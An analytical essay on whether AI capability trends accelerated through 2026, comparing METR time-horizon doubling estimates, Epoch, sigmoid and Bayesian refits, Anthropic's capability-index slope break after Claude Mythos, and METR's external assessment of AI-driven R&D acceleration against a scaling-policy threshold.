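When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, she had to judge whether METR's time horizon had begun to double faster. That winter, METR and three University of Pennsylvania academics published work on this question within two weeks of each other. METR shortened its estimate of the recent doubling time from more than five months to about four. The academics, using nearly the same measurements, argued that growth could soon level off.

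### From seven months to four

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240). Growth since 2024 looked faster, but they had little confidence in this because it was based on only seven leading models. On the long-run trend, AI would by about mid-2029 be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month, while on the faster trend it could do so in 2027 or even late 2026.

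The researchers found the fast pace before the slow one. At first they tested only recent models and estimated a doubling time of about six months, or about three if they kept only the models from 2024. The estimate varied too much to use for a forecast, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that even GPT-2, from 2019, could attempt. Including older models made the estimate more stable but also pulled it toward the pace of the early years. Pesaran and Timmermann describe this trade-off for a series with a break.

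OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was well above the long-run trend line. In a revised version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a gap that large would occur only 0.6 percent of the time if the old trend still held. They recommended formally testing for a break if the fast growth continued.

METR nevertheless considered its measurements during 2025 consistent with the historical trend. In January 2026 it re-estimated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks.

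| Models released since | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The "four months" that people now quote is the 131-day doubling time for models since 2023. More than half of the drop from 196 days comes from the new tasks, and the rest from leaving out the early years. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR considers the new set better but thinks it probably measures something slightly different.

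An analysis by Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 on its own capabilities index and to October 2024 on METR's horizon. METR's revision therefore came 15 to 21 months after the break. A delay of that length is about what one should expect. Two trends with doubling times $d_1$ and $d_2$ drift apart by a factor of two after

$$T = \frac{d_1 d_2}{d_2 - d_1}.$$

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time for models from 2024 at 143 days. The old trend's doubling time is 207 days, so $T$ is 463 days, or 15 months. METR (2026) says that the error in the measure for a single model has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A forecaster who waits for one model to show which trend holds will therefore be off by a factor of two by then.

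The next table projects both paces forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. All figures are in minutes on METR's original tasks.

| Model | Released | Old pace (207 days) | Pace of 2024 (143 days) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 66 | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 97 | 124 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19 November 2025 | 137 | 205 | 173 |
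| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 140 | 210 | 289 |

The forecast based on the faster pace was closer to METR's estimate for all four models, but METR's 95 percent interval for each model contained both forecasts. The last two models came out five days apart. METR's estimate for one fell between the two forecasts, and its estimate for the other was far above both.

### Is the speed-up in the models or in the measure?

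Some of the apparent speed-up may come from how METR measures the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that the stretch from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks is unusually easy for models to cross. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 39 minutes for o1 that December. Models therefore crossed much of this stretch in the year that growth seemed to speed up.

This can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in slightly less than a year, doubling every 97 days. Even if the horizon for Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its 95 percent interval, the doubling time would be 144 days.

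The long tasks are another weak point. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, who works there, pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025. METR also suspects that it has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. One attempt to correct for this lowers the horizons of the best models by around 30 percent, though the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

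In March 2026 METR also fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had made strong models look somewhat better and weak ones somewhat worse. The correction lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

Each of these problems makes the trend look only a little too steep. Between March 2023 and November 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 320 minutes, or six and a half doublings. Cutting the final figure by 30 percent would remove half a doubling and lengthen the doubling time by less than a tenth.

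### Testing curves on data they had not seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures, so it depends less on METR's choices. They were Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

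Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a line with one bend, placed at whatever date fitted best. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

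Epoch scored the curves by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had for technology costs. It started with only the early data (up to January 2024 for METR's horizon) and added one observation at a time. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.

On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up rather than followed a single line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across those three. The break was both a jump and a change in slope, since reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

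Epoch could not determine the new growth rate precisely. It repeated its comparison of curves after removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days, and counted a curve as close to the best if it ranked first at least 5 percent of the time. Several of the steepening curves met that threshold on each individual measure. Estimates of the size of the break also vary a lot. Epoch's earlier analysis estimated that METR's horizon grew 40 percent faster after October 2024, whereas METR's own figures for models since 2024 imply growth more than twice as fast as the long-run rate.

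WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for the benchmark's restricted conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for right answers. Developers have also worked hardest on those fields. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to check.

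Epoch also knew in hindsight that growth had picked up around the time of the first reasoning models. Nobody could have drawn a second line in early 2024, before any of those models had come out. The study is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but it did not test whether progress was about to level off, because Epoch included no sigmoid and constrained the smooth curves so that none could slow down.

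### The sigmoid from Wharton

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published on 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's turning point, after which each month adds less than the one before, fell on 6 June 2025. The three researchers concluded that the turning point had already passed, although METR had reported that a sigmoid would put it far in the future.

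The early turning point comes in large part from the scale Ge and colleagues used. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On that scale, an error as large as GPT-4's entire 5-minute horizon counts for less than a 4 percent error for Codex Max, so the last few models determine the shape of the curve.

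Those models' horizon had risen by 44 minutes in the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5, and by another 35 minutes in the 104 days to Codex Max. A nearly constant gain in minutes resembles the middle of a sigmoid. But doubling every 207 days would have taken GPT-5's horizon to 195 minutes by then, only 22 more than METR measured for Codex Max, and METR's interval for that model ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

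The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair, because METR had not tried to minimise that error and the sigmoid has more parameters. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's measurements on either side of the June 2025 turning point were 94 and 138 minutes, so the ceiling must have been between about three and four and a half hours. The paper left out Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes on 19 December, seven weeks before the paper came out. On 20 February METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Without METR's public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, the figure is still above seven hours.

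Astral Codex Ten put the paper first in a list of wrongly diagnosed sigmoids, ahead of the flat solar projections and the United Nations' repeated forecasts that falling birth rates would level off. This is a fair verdict on the single sigmoid. But Ge and colleagues had written that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a version of the paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the disclaimer but has a much firmer subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

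### A plateau in two parts

The paper also contains a second model, which has held up somewhat better. It splits the horizon $h$ into the ability $b$ of the underlying language model and the contribution $r$ of reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr).$$

Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids in the release date $t$, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. Because the two parts multiply, fast gains in reasoning can hide a slowdown in the underlying models. In the fit, the turning point is November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

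Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model, in which $k$ sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points multiply together. At first all $k$ add to the growth rate. Each stops contributing as it levels off, and the product stops growing after the last one does, so percentage growth can only slow down. In the fitted model it speeds up because reasoning switches on with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. But another new technique could also arrive partway through, so the plateau depends on whether one does. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can tell us whether one will.

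METR's series ended just before it could test this prediction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the best models could already do nearly all of the revised tasks. METR last added a model to the plot, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, and by then the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The evidence since then counts against the two-part model, though the comparison is rough. Doubling every 207 days from Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of about 10 hours in July 2026. Reasoning's contribution could at most double after its turning point, so if the underlying models had nearly levelled off by then, the ceiling was around 20 hours. In November, METR used a new set of longer tasks and measured the best models' time horizon at about a working week.

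### Four curves that agree about the past

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis that jointly estimates each task's difficulty, each model's ability and the growth of ability over time. It tries four shapes for that growth: a straight line (which makes the horizon grow exponentially), a quadratic, a power law and a sigmoid. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well. The table shows when the horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95 percent intervals. Some forecasters associate the 125-year level with the full automation of programming.

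| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Sigmoid | almost never | almost never |

With the straight line alone, the one-month date appears uncertain by about seven months either way. Allowing for the quadratic moves the central date by ten months, and allowing for the sigmoid, the date may never come. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but fitting it to the data hardly changed that date from the one assumed at the start.

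A METR researcher replied that the main analysis starts with models from 2023, and that the other curve shapes would probably fit older models poorly. A second run with the older models again showed little difference between the curves, but none of them closely fit the visible kink around mid-2024.

This fits with Epoch's results. The data show that the slope changed in 2024, but not whether the new slope is steepening, holding or starting to flatten. The reanalysis also tested predictions of results left out from anywhere in the series, whereas Epoch always predicted later models from earlier ones, which is closer to a forecaster's task. But Epoch's smooth curves could not flatten, so neither study shows how well a sigmoid would have forecast later results.

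### A slowdown with a stated cause

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act over many steps might have given "a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit". By early 2026 some forecasters, building on this idea, predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing power. They argued that developers had been able to expand it very quickly because it started from a tiny share.

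Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of the computing power used to train a model. Increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9 percent, and increasing it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. From then on, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

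On this view, the doubling time was about 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025 and would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would leave the horizon about 11 times higher than the old trend implied. It would stay about 11 times higher after that, so in the long run the speed-up would look like a large jump.

Some saw an early sign of the slowdown in the 80 percent horizon, which seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3. But that measure is sensitive to failures on short tasks. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon would have nearly doubled, while its 50 percent horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

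Growth in the 50 percent horizon has not clearly slowed. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon rose 3.3-fold in the seven or eight months after Opus 4.6, doubling every four to five months. That is slower than in the year before but close to METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

### What each call needed at the time

In March 2025, forecasters needed a second measure that did not share METR's tasks to support the case for a speed-up. Epoch's index now shows a break in April 2024, but Epoch introduced it only later in 2025. OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model six months earlier was already a plausible cause. A forecaster could reasonably have given the faster pace half the weight, which would have put the best model of November 2025 at about 170 minutes. That is well short of the 289 that METR measured, but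 closer than the old trend's 140. METR published the long-run trend as its main result and the faster one as an alternative, which was reasonable given the evidence it had.

The February 2026 plateau forecast should have included the Opus 4.5 result, which was already public. Ge and colleagues could also have fitted the same sigmoid to the models available in 2023, 2024 and early 2025 and counted how often it produced a turning point that later data didn't confirm. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a turning point in the latest data means anything. The forecast also wasn't based on a measured obstacle, like the heat that stopped clock speeds from rising or the midday prices that now hold back solar power. The two-part model includes causes of growth, but its ceiling comes from the curve fit, not from any known limit on reasoning.

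The paper is right about fragility, a claim that needed much less evidence. A sigmoid $x$ with ceiling $K$ falls below the exponential it started on by the fraction $x/K$. It is 10 percent below at a tenth of its ceiling, and does not fall below by a factor of two, the usual error for one of METR's models, until it reaches half its ceiling. METR gives this as the reason not to fit sigmoids, since small differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings. The data therefore could not rule out a plateau in February 2026, but they could not have ruled one out in 2022 either, so this was no reason to expect one in 2026 in particular.

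The argument about reinforcement learning has a cause, a size and a rough date, so people will be able to score it. Its weak point is that outsiders don't know how much computing power developers use for each kind of training. Anyone who expects the four-month doubling time to last has the same problem, and needs a reason to think that the gains from reinforcement learning are not a one-off. If the doubling time goes from four months back to seven, the formula for $T$ implies that the horizon will take about nine months to fall a factor of two behind the faster trend. By then METR will need tasks that take people several weeks.

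## Anthropic in 2026: a one-off jump or a faster trend

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security holes that the company gave it only to selected partners. The model also scored well above Anthropic's trend line for general ability. Over the next seven months Anthropic, METR and bloggers argued about whether the trend had jumped once or become steeper, and why.

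### The April measurement

Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's capabilities index. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both internal and public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

To look for a break, Anthropic takes each model's best-scoring configuration and keeps only the models that set a new record. It picks a break date, fits a straight line to the models on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3 across the three break dates Anthropic tried. The table shows the two extremes.

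| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later one. Let $s$ be the old slope, $\Delta$ the height of the newest model above the old line, and $T$ the number of years from the break date to that model. If the new line starts on the old one, then

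$$\text{ratio} = \frac{s + \Delta/T}{s} = 1 + \frac{\Delta}{sT}.$$

Anthropic later put Mythos 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year. The formula gives a ratio of 2.2 if the break is at Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos, and 3.6 if it is at Opus 4.6, 61 days before. (Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat because its lines also had to fit the other models and it had slightly different scores at the time.) The ratio grows without limit as the break date approaches the newest model's date. The figure of 4.28 depends on a single new model.

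The formula also shows how to tell a jump from a slope change. The ratio stays constant after a slope change, but after a jump it falls back toward 1 because $\Delta$ stays fixed while $T$ grows. For a jump of 5.8 points, the ratio would be 1.4 one year after the break and 1.2 after two years.

Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The sigmoid forecast of February 2026 lacked this refitting check. Anthropic gave no figures from the check, but said that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos, which made the score uncertain. Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in the same document that reported the bend, so it had not committed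 to a method before seeing the result.

Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. It didn't affect the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos and the method ignores models that don't set a record. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May (Anthropic, 2026), also ranked below Mythos, so it didn't change the ratio either. At 13.6 points a year, the old line would not have reached Mythos's score until September, so under this rule models could have stayed exactly on the old trend for five months without counting as evidence for it.

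### Four explanations

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* set out four possible explanations that spring. Mythos might be a fluke, since one noisy score should barely change the best estimate of a trend. It might have come from an unusually large training run. AI might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, so progress on them would keep speeding up. Or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to improve the models much faster.

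He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase with every model, so the old slope should resume afterwards. Opus 4.7, a model of the older, smaller class, stayed on the old line, which fits this reading. But it came out too soon after Mythos to have gained much from Mythos's help, so it is little evidence for or against a speed-up caused by AI.

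Todd also mentioned that Anthropic might have been catching up. It had been behind on Epoch's index, and when the writer Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to Epoch's scale, Mythos fell roughly on the industry-wide trend. A company that is catching up improves faster than the leaders for a while, even if progress at the frontier doesn't speed up.

Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward but denied that AI had doubled its pace. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI hadn't helped them much. Anthropic admitted that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public. It also investigated several early claims that Mythos had made a major discovery on its own. In each case, Mythos's contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind.

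Its other argument was about productivity. In an informal poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Progress does not speed up fourfold as a result, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the pace is proportional to productivity raised to a power $\varepsilon$, then $40^{\varepsilon} = 2$, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.19 and a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

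Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that a true fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. That implies an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, so doubling the pace would take a gain of less than sixfold. But in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he argued that Anthropic's gain was very unlikely to be fourfold. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic could give up AI and do equally well if every employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings. According to Todd, Greenblatt put the true gain at a factor of about 1.6, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2.

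Anthropic and Greenblatt therefore reached similar answers for opposite reasons. Anthropic largely believed its staff but thought productivity mattered little, while Greenblatt doubted the staff but thought productivity mattered more. If the staff were right and productivity mattered as much as Greenblatt thought, the pace was already close to double.

Polls like this are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Measures of output are not much better evidence. Engineers at Anthropic were contributing eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates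 the productivity gain.

Todd suggested watching several things over the following three months, including whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. Opus 4.8 was the first of these releases. At 28.8 points a year, a new record-setter at the end of May would have scored about four points more than Mythos, but Opus 4.8 scored less than Mythos. Opus 4.8 belonged to the smaller class of model, so this was not a clean test, but someone who had to choose between a one-off jump and a faster trend in early June would reasonably have chosen the jump.

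### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence came in November. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

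METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main public evidence is the AECI, including scores for unreleased models, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

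That interval covers only the noise within one analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lower end would mean hardly any speed-up. Pooling the models of all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower pooled figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make the pooled figure misleading.

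EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR was confident training compute had not begun to grow faster. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. In informal polls, some had put AI's contribution as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these polls little weight. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

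Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

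METR published its AECI graph, so outsiders can refit the slope and argue about it, and several have. But the redactions prevent them from checking the 80 percent figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be hinting that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

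### Did Anthropic repeat 2024?

After the assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI. The speed-up across the field in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled when it began training reasoning models at scale. Anthropic's slope did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in Epoch's public index without any internal data. If AI had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, one would expect some company to be moving at four times the original pace, but each of these two has doubled its pace only once.

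The argument is a good one because it shows that a company's slope can double without help from AI. Nobody credits OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that AI sped up the company's progress. METR itself listed a related worry, that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 had been unusually slow.

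The pooled estimate is partial evidence against the catch-up explanation. If Anthropic had only caught up, the pace for all developers together should have stayed about the same, but METR found that it rose by a factor of 1.4. Nostalgebraist partly answers this objection by pointing out that Anthropic's slope was somewhat steeper than OpenAI's before their respective breaks. It is therefore also steeper now, and Anthropic's move to the front would speed up the field a little. The timing also counts against the explanation, because Anthropic had sold a reasoning model since February 2025, eight months before the break. The explanation holds only if the large-scale version of the training came much later than the first product.

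Both accounts could be partly right, which is consistent with what METR wrote. Its 80 percent refers to the acceleration in October 2026, and it thinks other factors helped start the faster progress a year earlier. Reasoning training could have raised the slope in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it high once the easy gains from that training ran out. The two explanations differ more clearly about 2027. OpenAI's line stayed roughly straight after its break, so Anthropic's should too if its break is a late copy of OpenAI's. If AI is speeding up its own development, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper.

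Grendel1209 (2026) used OpenAI's data to raise another objection in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, arguing that if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should also have had a large effect at OpenAI, whose models were not far behind. Figures OpenAI published in November showed its researchers using about ten times as much AI output as in July and changing about eight times as much code, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. This fits the view that computing power limits research more than labour does. But AI could also help by making each experiment cheaper or better chosen, which a count of experiments would not show.

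### A jump and a slope change together

METR's 1.9 comes from fitting a change of slope without a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) refitted the published graph with both a jump and a change of slope. When the fit left out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models and allowed a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the slope before. A second fit started the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos appeared, to give researchers time to use it, and the ratio was 1.69.

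Mowshowitz accepts that, from the public models alone, one can argue for a single step at Mythos with no other change. He says the unreleased models rule this out because they continue to rise at the faster pace. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that the data rule out a jump alone. But he noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If they are other versions of the same models, as he suspects, they are not really independent evidence.

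He still found it hard to believe that there had been no jump, given how much better Mythos was than Opus 4.7. METR's confidence about compute makes a jump harder to explain, because a larger training run would have been the obvious cause. He raised the possibility that Mythos received as much compute as the trend implied while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 received less. There is still little information about compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but Mythos may be an exception.

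In dprkay's fit, the Opus models rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross if both continued, so one of them has to change slope. He suggests that the Opus models were catching up because Anthropic could now train them on Mythos's output, though he thinks this is only part of the explanation. He guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. He also lists ordinary causes such as hiring. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

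The remaining disagreement about the slope changes a one-year forecast fairly little. Over the next year, a slope of 1.63 gives about 20 months of progress at the old pace, and a slope of 1.9 gives about 23. A jump with no slope change would give 12 months. A forecaster who includes a jump in the fit but still expects faster growth will therefore be close to METR's forecast for some time.

### How the April readings did

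The next table takes each reading of Mythos that a forecaster could have adopted in April and extends it to the end of October. The last row is METR's estimate, converted using the new slope of about 29 points a year that dprkay reads from its graph. Anthropic has rescored its models since April, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Reading | Points above the old line by late October |
|---|---|
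| Mythos was a fluke | 0 |
| One-off jump | 6 |
| Slope change at Opus 4.5 (ratio 1.86) | 12 |
| Slope change at Opus 4.6 (ratio 4.28) | 38 |
| METR's estimate (ratio 1.9) | 14, with a range of 8 to 27 |

The forecast with the smaller slope change was the most accurate. It had the advantage of not depending entirely on Mythos, because its new stretch included Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The estimate of 4.28 had a larger error than a forecast of no break. The one-off jump, which looked like the better forecast in June, was too low by about eight points, or more than half a year of progress at the old pace. That forecast falls just outside METR's 95 percent interval but well within the range METR got by varying its method.

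Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whose results seemed to favour a one-off jump, belong to a smaller class of model than Mythos. A forecaster who compared models only within their class would have waited for the next model as large as Mythos, or for an Opus model released long enough after Mythos to have benefited from it. Forecasters who trusted the productivity estimates did worse. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration either. If METR's 80 percent guess is right, AI was adding much more than that by October.

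### A threshold chosen in advance

Anthropic had decided in advance what size of change would matter. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety precautions to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company treats as AI doubling the pace of progress. Few of the forecasters discussed so far committed to a number before they saw the data. Because Anthropic did, outsiders could say it was wrong, which they could not have done if it had only promised to watch for a large change.

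But only the number was clearly settled. The AECI slope compares the present pace with the past pace, whereas the threshold compares it with the pace Anthropic's researchers would manage without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold despite the doubling. The figure would be a little higher if AI was already helping before October 2025, but nobody has measured by how much.

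The threshold also concerns what a model will do, whereas the slope reflects what earlier models did. In April, Anthropic pointed out that even if AI had caused the bend, the models responsible would be those that came before Mythos. It concluded that Mythos did not cross the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Doubling the slope adds only about 14 points a year, so it takes five months to raise scores as much as Mythos did at once. An alarm based on the slope ratio would therefore have been triggered by a one-off jump but slow to detect the change the policy was meant to catch.

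Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

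These measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Even for the AECI slope, METR's interval implies roughly a 40 percent chance that the ratio was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further in November and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

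A better rule would have tied the precautions to a probability, for example by requiring them once the chance of a doubling passed 20 percent. It would also have specified the measure, the comparison period and the people who make the estimate. Anthropic would then have had to act while the estimate was still uncertain, and a small change in the central figure would have mattered much less.

In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave outsiders another series to check: the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, so a speed-up that came only from reinforcement learning would bend the AECI line but not the loss curve. If both bend at the same time, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes less likely.

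## How AI timeline forecasts respond to a declared change of pace

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Most extend a trend. When METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, forecasters had to decide how to extend the new trend.

Forecasters who think the pace of AI progress has changed could replace the old slope with the recent one. They could also assume a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, or model the cause of the change by assuming that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

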